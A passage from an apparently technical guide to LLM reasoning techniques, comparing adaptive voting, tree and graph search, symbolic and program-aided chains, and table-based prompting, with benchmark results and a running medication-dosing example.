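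One way to save is to vote only on some questions. Yang and colleagues have the model write one chain first and call for a vote only when its word-by-word confidence is low or other signs suggest that a vote could help. If this happens for a share *q* of the questions, the average cost in chains is

C = 1 + (N − 1) × q,

provided the first chain counts as one of the votes. With five votes on 30% of questions, that is 2.2 chains per question instead of 5. Their method removed 36% to 79% of the cost of always voting and kept about 98% of the accuracy, but the margins of error on the accuracy were wide.

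Another way is to stop sampling once the result is clear. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced one such rule, Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, it compares the votes for the leading answer, *v*₁, with those for the runner-up, *v*₂. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, the rule treats the leader's true share as unknown, with a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution. It stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold. If the threshold is 95%, it stops at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2.

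Loo cites savings of up to 7.9 times with almost no loss of accuracy for this rule. In *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), Li, Yuan and colleagues used a different stopping rule that needed 80.1% fewer samples on GSM8K but only 33.8% fewer on the harder MATH benchmark, with similar accuracy. The savings shrink on difficult questions because the answers take longer to settle. In *BARS* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, the number of samples needed to identify the more frequent one grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between their shares, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the samples needed. Their method can decline to answer when the gap looks too small to resolve with the samples allowed. On GSM8K it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote over eight, but declined 18.8% of the questions.

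For the dosing orders, a practical rule would be to sample up to ten chains, stop at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2, and send the order to a pharmacist if the vote never reaches one of these leads. Assuming independent samples and a yes-or-no verdict, the rule would have these results:

| Chance that one chain is correct | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Sent to the pharmacist | Average number of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
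| 90% | 95% | under 0.1% | 5% | 5.4 |
| 60% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 8.8 |
| 40% | 4% | 25% | 71% | 8.8 |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 5.4 |

The rule sends most of the uncertain orders to the pharmacist, but it handles an order that the model consistently misreads as quickly as an easy one. Because the votes look the same in the first and last rows, measuring how often the last row occurs requires orders with known verdicts. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample in each new field before relying on agreement, and reporting the error rate among the answers that pass.

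## Searching through a tree of partial solutions

A vote over many chains can't help much when nearly all of them go wrong at the first step. Tree of thoughts has the model judge its own partial solutions, so that a program can drop bad ones and continue from better ones. The method did very well on a few puzzles in 2023, but it takes a lot of computation and depends on how well the model can judge a partial solution.

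### Four design choices

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, took the idea from research of the 1950s that described problem solving as a search through a tree. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, made up of the question and the steps so far. Anyone who sets up such a search has to decide four things:

1. What counts as one thought. A thought is the piece of text that the search adds at each step, such as a word, an equation or a paragraph. It should be small enough for the model to write varied candidates, but large enough to judge. A single token usually says too little, and a whole book is too much to write coherently in one go.
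2. How the model generates candidates. It can write several independently from the same prompt, which suits long thoughts because they will differ anyway. For short thoughts such as equations, it works better to ask for a list in one reply, so that the model avoids repeating itself.
3. How the model scores partial solutions. It can rate each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can compare several and vote for the best. Voting suits qualities that are hard to rate in isolation, such as how well a text hangs together.
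4. Which search to run. Breadth-first search extends every surviving partial solution by one step and then keeps the best *b*. Depth-first search follows the most promising one until it is finished or its score falls too low, then goes back a step and tries the next candidate.

An ordinary program runs the search and calls the model only to write and score thoughts.

### One puzzle, step by step

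In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Yao and colleagues made each thought one operation, so a solution takes three thoughts. They used breadth-first search, keeping the best five candidates at each step (*b* = 5), and had GPT-4 score each candidate three times.

For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first list of proposals might include these:

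| Operation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

A good scorer rejects the third, and the search never returns to it. From 6, 9 and 13, the model might next propose 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, or 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. No single operation turns 7 and 9 into 24, but 4 × 6 = 24, so the scorer should rate the second proposal "sure". The full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

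The program calls the model for proposals once at the first step and five times at each of the other two, which makes 11 calls. Suppose the model proposes eight operations per call in the first two steps. In the last step only two numbers remain, which allow six operations. The program scores each of the 8 + 40 + 30 = 78 partial solutions three times, which takes 234 calls. The total is 245 calls for one puzzle, about 95% of them for scoring.

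### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 7.3% | not given |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% | not given |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% | $0.47 |
| Up to ten corrections of a direct answer | 27% | not given |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
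| Tree of thoughts, *b* = 1 | 45% | not given |
| Tree of thoughts, *b* = 5 | 74% | $0.74 |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right. The correction method also had an advantage, because the program flagged wrong equations to the model. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first operation, which explains why checking early helped so much.

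The second task was to write four paragraphs that end in four given, unrelated sentences. The model wrote five plans and voted five times for the best, then did the same with five passages based on that plan. GPT-4 scored the passages for coherence on a ten-point scale. Direct answering averaged 6.19 and cost $0.06 per passage, a chain of thought averaged 6.93 and cost $0.07, and the tree averaged 7.56 and cost $0.32. In a blind comparison, some of the researchers preferred the tree's passage 41 times and the chain's 21 times, with 38 ties. But repeatedly revising a direct answer raised its average to 7.67, slightly above the tree's.

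The third task was solving 20 small crosswords, for which the tree method used depth-first search. Direct answering got 14% of the words right, chain of thought got 15.6%, and tree search got 60% and completed four puzzles. Without backtracking, tree search got only 20% of the words right. The crossword experiments cost under $100 in total, or less than $5 per puzzle. The search sometimes abandoned a correct branch because GPT-4 did not recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum".

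In the Game of 24 and the crosswords, each step is small, an early choice limits the later ones, and a dead end is often visible before the solution is complete. Most everyday questions have less of this structure. Compared with a chain of thought, a simple tree search raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 GSM8K problems and from 82% to 83% on 100 StrategyQA questions. The dosing order has one obvious route to the answer, so a search would have no alternatives to compare.

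### Merging branches

In a tree, each partial solution extends a single earlier one, so two branches cannot combine their results. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit with a method that can merge several thoughts into one. The method can also send a thought back to the model for improvement.

To sort a long list of digits, for example, the model splits the list, sorts the pieces separately and merges them. A program scores each attempt by counting neighbouring digits in the wrong order and adding the number of missing or surplus digits. If the input is 3, 1, 2, 2, 0 and the model returns 0, 2, 1, 3, one pair is out of order and one 2 is missing, so the error score is 2. Besta and colleagues report that this method improved sorting quality by about 62% over tree of thoughts and cost over 31% less. It suits work that divides into parts, such as combining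 several documents, but someone has to design the sequence of splits and merges for each kind of task, and most tasks lack an exact score like the one for sorting.

### How good the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had a 13-billion-parameter model write database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. Their scorer was a program that had access to the right answers but made mistakes at a rate they could set. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples a few complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only at about 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

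Real models mostly fell short of that level. GPT-4 Turbo chose a correct database query over a wrong one about 76% of the time, though it reached 94% on the GSM8K programs. GPT-3.5's accuracy at this task rose from 67% to 90% on one set of queries when it could see whether each query ran and what it returned. Even with this improvement, tree search answered 66% of those questions correctly, and re-ranking answered 67%. When an incorrect partial program got a high score, tree search kept extending it and explored few alternatives.

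Scoring errors also compound over the steps. If only one branch leads to the solution and the scorer keeps it 90% of the time at each step, the branch survives three steps 73% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, came to a different conclusion, that the model proposing the steps matters more. These are their results on the Game of 24, with Llama 3 models writing the steps:

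| Model writing the steps | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Tree, 2B scorer | Tree, 8B scorer | Tree, 70B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Tree search did worse than direct answering when the weaker model generated the steps, regardless of which scorer was used. With the stronger model generating them, replacing the 2B scorer with an 8B one tripled the success rate, but increasing the scorer to 70B added almost nothing.

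The two findings are compatible. It is easy to tell whether 4 and 6 can make 24, so a modest scorer is good enough, and the hard part is proposing the right operations. An unfinished database query is much harder to judge. Chen, White and colleagues had their model complete each partial program before scoring it, because models in early trials struggled to judge unfinished ones.

Where scoring is easy, a cheaper model can do it. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) solved 76% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles for $159.87 when GPT-4 both proposed and scored the steps. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, they solved 72% for $33.53. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 scored them, they solved only 38%. The success rate fell steeply with random scores, so the scorer did contribute.

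They also had GPT-4 judge complete answers, and it approved nearly all of them. On GSM8K it accepted 99.2% of the correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones, and on HotpotQA it rejected only 2.9% of the wrong ones. These figures are for an older model answering only yes or no, but a scorer that accepts most wrong answers is almost useless for guiding a search.

### Search against plain sampling

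A tree search that makes hundreds of model calls should be compared with a method given the same budget. Wang, Jain and colleagues made this comparison on the Game of 24 and found that tree of thoughts clearly beat voting with GPT-4, because voting stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, voting did considerably better than tree of thoughts.

Voting is a weak baseline here, because a program can check any proposed equation. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 150 direct attempts per puzzle with such a checker solved 70% of the same 100 puzzles, close to the tree's 74%. The paper uses 150 attempts because that many chains of thought would cost about as much as one tree search. Direct answers are shorter, and 150 of them would cost only about $0.20 per puzzle at the prices Yao and colleagues paid. But Yao and colleagues solved only 33% of the puzzles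 with 100 direct attempts each, so differences in the prompt or the model version probably account for part of the result.

Other elaborate methods have had similar trouble. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), repeated sampling beat two methods that have a model criticise and revise its own answers. The comparison used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and gave each method the same number of tokens.

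### Cheaper searches and specialised domains

Pruning more partial solutions can reduce the computation a search needs. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) drops partial solutions that contain nothing new, and calculates that this could remove an average of 88.2% of the states in the Game of 24. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% of the puzzles with 15,300 tokens, fewer than tree of thoughts used.

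Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors*, replaced the model's self-scoring with a small predictor. To train it, they took 20 to 200 problems with known answers from each benchmark and had the model build trees of solutions. Each finished solution scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. Each earlier step got the average score of the steps that followed it, multiplied by a factor such as 0.99 so that shorter routes scored slightly higher. The predictor learned to estimate these scores from the model's internal activations and from how closely a step resembled the ones before it.

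In use, the model writes one candidate and the predictor scores it. If the score reaches a threshold such as 0.7, the search accepts the step and writes no alternatives. Otherwise it generates the rest and compares them. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets:

| Test | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts | Tree with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
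| GSM8K | 89.1% (800) | 92.8% (3,975) | 92.4% (992) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% (2,680) | 94.2% (6,168) | 94.2% (3,442) |
| GPQA | 44.8% (4,089) | 48.6% (12,964) | 49.7% (8,230) |
| BoardgameQA (logic) | 34.0% (4,425) | 42.0% (18,645) | 46.0% (8,985) |

Across the three models tested, the predictor saved between 26% and 75% of the tokens that tree of thoughts used. But the "domains" were mathematics, science questions and logic, and the tests of moving a predictor to new data used only mathematics. A clinic or law firm would need its own problems with known answers and a model whose activations it can read, which rules out most commercial services. The experiments also didn't compare the predictor with voting. On GPQA, the ordinary tree used about as many tokens as three chains, and a vote over three chains might have gained as much.

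Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain or tree?*, tried a different structure, the matrix of thought. The model writes several thoughts in turn, each prompted with part of the previous one and a request to try something different. It then merges them, corrects the result against retrieved documents and starts the next round from there. With GPT-4o-mini, the method solved 66% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 36% for tree of thoughts, 28% for chain of thought and 17% for direct answering.

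On questions that need facts, the structure itself contributed little. On HotpotQA, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, direct answering scored 0.380, tree of thoughts 0.368 and the matrix 0.452. Without the retrieved documents, the matrix scored 0.384, so nearly all its advantage over direct answering came from the documents.

Tang and colleagues also had the model answer open questions in biology, law, computer science and physics. GPT-4o judged the matrix's answers better than those of a tree method with retrieval in about 82% of comparisons in biology and law and 85% in computer science and physics. The matrix took 3.2 minutes per biology question, and the tree method took 22.4. But a model's judgement doesn't establish that a legal answer is right, and this test did not compare the matrix with direct answering or a vote.

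### Search inside a single chain

A model can also search within one reply. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) put written-out searches, including failed attempts, into the prompt as examples. The model then explored several options and used fewer tokens than tree of thoughts, although it sometimes kept searching after it had found the solution.

Training has since made such prompts less necessary. Reasoning models learn to try a strategy, notice a mistake and go back, all within one chain. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers can also run a tree search and train a model on the good solutions it finds, so that later models need less external search.

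A reasoning model can backtrack on its own, but an external search guarantees that several options are considered and lets a program check each step. The results on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini don't show how much external search would add to a current reasoning model, so it makes sense to first try the simpler option of raising the effort setting.

### When to use a tree

Tree search is worth testing when the first steps often decide the outcome, the model can propose several sensible next steps, and those steps can be judged reliably. The best check is a program, such as a compiler or a set of unit tests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 10% to 40% over a single attempt in mathematics and programming, where such checks exist, but usually only marginal gains in open-ended writing. They suggest using about 20% to 30% of the computation for scoring. For short or easy tasks, they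 recommend re-ranking or a small vote. Labelling a message produces no partial solutions to judge, and the performance of tree search has collapsed on topic classification, as a later section describes.

Several signs suggest that a tree is failing:

- The scorer can't tell good steps from bad ones. Collect pairs of correct and incorrect partial solutions and count how often it prefers the correct one. At 80% or less, re-ranking will probably do better.
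- Random scores give about the same accuracy as the model's scores.
- The tree contains the right solution but returns another. In the crosswords, the search reached the full solution of seven puzzles and returned only four. If the right solution never appears, the fault lies with the proposals or the pruning.
- The branches say the same thing in different words, so the search is paying for copies.
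- Keeping more branches raises the cost but not the accuracy.
- Independent attempts with the same budget do as well, using a vote or, where one exists, a program that checks the answers.

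## Writing the steps as symbols, code or tables

A program can check an equation or a line of code far more easily than a sentence, which is one reason to ask a model for steps in a stricter form. The model can write its steps in a formal notation and work them out itself, write code or logic for a separate program to execute, or keep ordinary words and numbers and change only the layout, for instance to a table. Only the second method takes the calculation away from the model, though people often discuss all three together.

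### The dosing order in three forms

As equations, the steps for the dosing order are:

- dose = 15 × 70 = 1,050 mg
- doses per day = 24 / 8 = 3
- daily total = 1,050 × 3 = 3,150 mg
- 3,150 > 3,000, so the answer is no

The model still works out every number here, so it can still miscalculate. In program-aided prompting, it writes a short program and leaves the numbers to a Python interpreter:

```python
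dose = 15 * 70
doses_per_day = 24 / 8
total = dose * doses_per_day
print("yes" if total <= 3000 else "no")
```

The interpreter prints "no", and the model never has to multiply anything. As a table, the same steps look like this:

| Step | Subquestion | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How large is each dose? | 15 × 70 | 1,050 mg |
| 2 | How many doses are there in a day? | 24 / 8 | 3 |
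| 3 | What is the daily total? | 1,050 × 3 | 3,150 mg |
| 4 | Is the total within the limit? | 3,150 > 3,000 | no |

Writing the steps as symbols, code or tables does not prevent the model from misreading a medication order. If the model mistakenly counts two doses a day, the interpreter will multiply by two correctly and the program will still approve the order.

### Logic that the model works out itself

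Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a method that prompts one model in four roles:

1. The translator rewrites the facts and the question in a logical notation.
2. The planner breaks the problem into smaller steps.
3. The solver carries out the plan by applying rules of logic.
4. The verifier checks the translation against the original wording and each step against the rules, and corrects any errors it finds.

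In one of their examples, six players tied on the leaderboard of a golf tournament, and one of the six was from Belgium. Descampe is from Belgium and is on the leaderboard, and the question is whether she was in the tie. An ordinary chain of thought concluded that she was. Translated into logic, the fact about the tie is ∃x (Tie(x, sixWay) ∧ From(x, Belgium)), meaning that some player x was in the tie and came from Belgium. This does not imply Tie(Descampe, sixWay), because another Belgian might have been on the leaderboard, so the correct answer is "uncertain".

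The table below gives the results for GPT-4. It includes *Logic-LM* (2023), a method in which the model only translates the problem. A separate program, called a solver, then works out the answer by applying logical rules mechanically.

| Test | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Symbolic Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deductions) | 77.4% | 98.8% | 83.2% | 99.6% |
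| ProofWriter (artificial deductions) | 52.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| FOLIO (deductions in natural English) | 69.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 71.3% | 75.3% | 87.6% | 93.0% |
| AR-LSAT (law school logic puzzles) | 33.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% | 43.9% |

The symbolic method uses four prompts instead of one, but the extra computation probably doesn't explain its gains. Voting over several chains and tree of thoughts also use extra computation, yet they scored 69.3% and 70.3% on ProofWriter, far below the symbolic method. On FOLIO, both did slightly worse than a single chain.

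The method depends on how well the model handles logic. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it scored 57.8% on FOLIO, hardly better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting (57.4%) and below Logic-LM (62.7%).

Translation alone helped little on most of the tests. When Xu and colleagues kept the translator but removed the other three roles, accuracy was 55.8% on ProofWriter and 68.7% on FOLIO, close to direct answering. The exception was PrOntoQA, where accuracy reached 98.6%. Adding the planner and solver raised the average over the five tests from 67.1% to 77.5%, and adding the verifier raised it to 79.9%. Most of the verifier's benefit came from FOLIO and LogicalDeduction, and it made no difference on ProofWriter.

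*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) describes a lighter version that needs only one model call. It adds a few symbols to the worked examples to mark which rule each step uses and what follows from it. The method clearly beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, but not on FOLIO, whose premises read more like ordinary prose.

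Symbols can also stand for relative positions. Chain-of-Symbol, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces phrases like "brick A is on top of brick B" in the worked examples with a short code like "A/B". On a task of working out the order in which to pick up stacked bricks, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 31.8% with steps in words to 92.6% with steps in symbols, and the steps in the examples took about a third as many tokens. The task is artificial, and "on top of" has only one meaning in it.

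### Code and logic that a program runs

Program-aided language models (PAL), introduced in 2022, are prompted with worked examples whose solutions are Python code. The model writes similar code for the new question, and an interpreter runs it. Program-of-Thought, from about the same time, works in much the same way.

Logic-LM uses a model to translate a logic problem into symbols for a solver, and then a model or a set of fixed rules puts the solver's answer back into words. Because the solver is deterministic, its reasoning is guaranteed to be valid if the translation is correct, but the translation is often wrong. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 scored 15.6 points lower with Logic-LM than with an ordinary chain of thought, even though the deductions are simple.

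Another limitation is that an interpreter will run a sound calculation even if it is based on a false inference. *SymStep* (2026) points out that PAL and Program-of-Thought leave the individual logical steps unchecked. It also criticises Faithful CoT, which translates the chain for a solver only after it is finished, when an early error has already affected the later steps. SymStep therefore uses a symbolic program to check each intermediate claim as the model makes it.

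### Planning the solution and carrying it out

A program could help because writing it makes the model plan, or because the interpreter calculates better than the model. Sprague and colleagues separated these effects by comparing five methods:

- direct answering
- an ordinary chain of thought
- writing a formal plan and then giving the answer at once
- writing a formal plan and then working through it in written steps
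- writing a formal plan and having a separate program execute it

The plan was a Python program for arithmetic problems and a set of logical formulas for the others. A Python interpreter ran the programs, and an automated theorem prover called Z3 handled the formulas. The tests were GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers called GSM8K-Hard, two parts of the logic benchmark ContextHub, and FOLIO. These are the average accuracies over four models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini:

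| Test | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Plan, then answer at once | Plan, then written steps | Plan, then program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26% | 83% | 28% | 78% | 81% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8% | 38% | 10% | 38% | 60% |
| ContextHub, deduction | 44% | 61% | 53% | 61% | 84% |
| ContextHub, abduction | 44% | 51% | 51% | 55% | 70% |
| FOLIO | 62% | 63% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

In arithmetic, nearly all the gain came from carrying out the steps, and the plan alone barely helped. Even with a correct program written out, models couldn't state its result without working through it. The split is less clear in logic. In deduction, the plan alone gave roughly half the gain from a chain of thought. In abduction, which means reasoning back from a result to what could explain it, the plan alone did as well as the chain.

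The separate program helped most on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub, where it scored about 20 points higher than a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. But on ordinary GSM8K, the three stronger models did slightly better with a chain of thought. GPT-4o mini scored 94.2% with the chain and 90.5% with the interpreter. When the numbers are small, there are few arithmetic errors to remove, and writing the program introduces new errors.

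### When the translation fails

On FOLIO, the solver did worse than direct answering, largely because between 17% and 47% of the formulas, depending on the model, failed to execute, and the scoring rule then picked an answer at random. For GPT-4o mini, about a quarter failed. If a third of the random guesses were right, the formulas that ran gave the correct answer about 72% of the time, slightly above the model's 70.4% with a chain of thought. The questions whose formulas failed may have been harder than the rest, but in practice a system could fall back on a chain of thought instead of guessing.

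*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) also found chain of thought more accurate than methods that use a solver. Qwen2.5 7B's two most common translation errors were symbols that the solver could not read and predicates with an inconsistent number of terms, such as From(Descampe, Belgium) in one line and From(Descampe) in another. With chain of thought, models often answered "true" or "false" when the correct answer was "uncertain", as in the golf example.

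A faulty translation is easy to notice when the formula won't run, but others run and give a wrong answer. In one GSM8K question, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. By Kelly's account there were 48 / 1.2 = 40 people, but a program that computes 48 × 0.8 runs without error and returns 38.4. Here the fraction of a person shows that the answer is wrong, but with other numbers the result could look reasonable.

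These silent errors matter more as models improve. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke compared chains of thought with solvers on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, and on artificial problems of controlled difficulty. Small models struggled mainly to write valid formulas, and larger ones to capture the meaning correctly. On the three standard tests, a solver added less than 2% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because these tests have become too easy for them. The solver-based methods held up better on the artificial problems, so a solver may still be worthwhile for long or cluttered logic. With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters matched the commercial ones.

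### Changing only the layout

*Tab-CoT* (Jin and Lu, 2023) replaces "Let's think step by step" with a table header, `|step|subquestion|process|result|`, and uses no worked examples. The model fills in the rows, and a second call extracts the answer, as with the original phrase. The dosing table above uses this header.

They tested two OpenAI models from 2022, a text model and the code-writing Codex. The average accuracies on six sets of arithmetic problems were:

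| Model | Direct answering | "Let's think step by step" | Table header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | 42.7% | 60.4% | 58.6% |
| Codex | 27.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% |

The table raised Codex's average by 13 points but slightly lowered the text model's. When each prompt is paired with its better model, the table's advantage is only 2.2 points. Jin and Lu suggest that filling in a table resembles writing code, which would explain why Codex benefited. Exact formatting also mattered. When they replaced the vertical bars with commas in a simple test, Codex no longer continued the pattern in the data.

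Writing the steps in a table doesn't prevent arithmetic errors. One problem was to find the total number of sweets in 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 boxes of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box. The text model wrote the correct expression, 2(4) + 5(4), in its table but evaluated it as 24 instead of 28, a mistake a code interpreter would not have made.

With worked examples in the prompt, Codex averaged 78.2% with tables and 77.2% with ordinary chains. The whole difference came from one dataset, SVAMP, and tables did slightly worse on GSM8K. GPT-3.5, a newer model, averaged 78.9% with the table header and 76.3% with the step-by-step phrase, with a larger gain of 9.5 points on GSM8K. It often included a table in its reply to the step-by-step phrase anyway, usually to organise the facts in the question.

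### Choosing the columns

Jin and Lu removed one column at a time to see what each contributed to Codex's average:

| Columns in the header | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step, subquestion, process, result | 62.6% |
| Step, subquestion, process | 60.9% |
| Step, subquestion, result | 61.3% |
| Step, process, result | 57.2% |
| Subquestion, process, result | 54.3% |

The most useful column is the one that only numbers the rows. Leaving out the "process" column, which holds the working, did little harm, probably because the subquestion and its result already record most of a short step.

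Task-specific headers could do much better or much worse than the general one. When joining the last letters of four words, Codex scored 25.2% with the general header and 72.8% with the columns "step", "word", "last letter" and "answer", while the text model scored 57.6% with the step-by-step phrase. When tracking a coin through a series of flips, Codex scored 96.2% with the columns "step", "name", "flip or not" and "result", but only 68.0% with a header that asked for the coin's state before and after each flip, which seems equally suited to the task. Jin and Lu think the before-and-after layout discouraged the model from using the rows above. Someone designing a header for contracts or patient records can't tell from its appearance whether it will work.

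Taking a vote over the answers from several headers is one way to reduce that risk. A vote over three similar headers averaged 68.2%, against 62.6% for the best of them alone, even though one of the three was chosen because it was likely to do worse.

On commonsense questions, the tables mostly avoided harm that ordinary steps had done. Without worked examples, CommonsenseQA scores were 69.0% with direct answering, 54.6% with the step-by-step phrase and 68.4% with a table. On StrategyQA, direct answering scored 3.3%, so far below chance that the answer extraction must have failed. The table's 50.4% on the same test therefore says little about its benefit. Results with worked examples are easier to interpret:

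| Test | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 82.3% | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| StrategyQA | 67.1% | 73.2% | 72.0% |

The table was not the best choice on either test. Jin and Lu conclude that commonsense questions have no fixed solution pattern for a table to follow, and that a layout can't make up for missing knowledge.

### Questions about a table

Tab-CoT turns a question in words into a table of steps. Chain-of-Table, which Zilong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, answers questions about an existing table. The model chooses an operation, such as selecting rows, adding a column or sorting, and a program applies it. The resulting table goes into the next prompt, so the successive tables serve as the chain of thought. To find which patients exceeded a limit most often, for example, the program might keep only the orders above the limit, group them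 by patient and sort the counts.

A prompting method that helps with logic puzzles can fail to help with questions about tables. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (Maurya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prompting methods on TableBench, whose tables come largely from financial reports and sports results, using 17 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Symbolic Chain-of-Thought, which had improved results on logic puzzles, did better than an ordinary chain on 6 models and worse on 11, including all six specially trained on tables. Across all 17, it averaged 22.5%, against 25.5% for an ordinary chain, and used about 40% more tokens.

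The symbolic method raised accuracy from 37.3% to 44.7% for Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 33.0% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The stronger Qwen3 models gained, which fits the earlier contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but the results for the other models don't closely follow size or age.

Maurya and colleagues also proposed TableGrid Navigation, a prompt that has the model analyse the table, carry out an operation, validate the result and repeat if necessary, all without running a program. The abstract reports an improvement of 3.8 points over the strongest alternative. In the full results, however, the best model, Qwen3-8B, scored 48.5% with this prompt and 47.2% with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, so the lead was 1.3 points. Rewording the new prompt while keeping its structure lowered the score by 3 points, to 45.5%, which is more than its lead over ReAct. TableGrid Navigation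 beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on only 7 of the 17 models.

### A decision path as a guide

Patient and credit records also come as tables, but predicting a diagnosis or a default from them is a different task from looking up a value. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSS*, tested whether a symbolic guide could help. They first trained a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by a series of thresholds. For each record, they extracted the path through the tree, such as "age > 26.5, BMI > 9.625", and put it into GPT-4.1's prompt. The resulting accuracies were:

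| Prediction | Direct answering | Written reasoning | Reasoning with the path | Decision tree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loan approval | 81.2% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| Diabetes | 77.5% | 77.5% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
| Good or bad credit risk | 35.0% | 57.3% | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| Stage of Alzheimer's disease | 70.8% | 62.1% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Loan default | 70.0% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 77.5% |

Written reasoning greatly raised the score on credit risk, but the result is still worse than always answering "good", since about 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks. On the Alzheimer's data, with 759 test cases, written reasoning lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and adding the path only recovered that loss. GPT-4.1 with the path did worse than the tree alone on four of the five tasks. The home loan, diabetes and credit risk tests had only 62 to 100 cases per run, so small differences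 on them mean little.

The paths were more useful for training than for prompting. Yi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations that followed the correct paths, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them. The trained model beat both GPT-4.1 and the decision tree on every task, reaching 85.7% on diabetes and 76.1% on Alzheimer's disease. Part of the gain came from medical and financial knowledge in the explanations. When the team replaced feature names with labels such as "Feature A", the trained model did only about as well as the tree. Prompting alone could not reproduce these gains, so a good result from training on symbolic steps is not evidence that the same steps will help in a prompt.

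### Where formal steps suit a specialised field

Formal steps work best in fields whose terms and rules have agreed meanings and whose answers depend on quantities. The dosing order meets these conditions, as do many numerical questions on financial reports. If a calculation recurs, a person can write and test the program once, so the model doesn't have to write it. The model only has to extract four numbers from each order: the amount per kg, the weight, the interval and the daily limit. The program can also reject impossible values, such as a weight of 700 kg, and staff can quickly check the four numbers against the order.

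Other problems have a formal outline but depend on judgement. Sprague and colleagues give the example of the murder mysteries in MuSR, where the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. A solver can apply that rule without error, but it can't decide whether an argument over money amounts to a motive. The model has to decide that first, and the solver then treats the model's answer as a fact. Many legal tests also combine conditions, some of which include terms that require judgement, such as "reasonable".

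Sorting the clinic's messages is harder still to formalise, because "urgent" has no agreed definition. The clinic could define it, for example by listing symptoms that always count as urgent, and a program would apply the list consistently. The model would still have to decide whether "a tight feeling when I climb the stairs" means chest pain. If most errors come from interpreting messages like this, translating the other steps into logic adds work and removes few errors.

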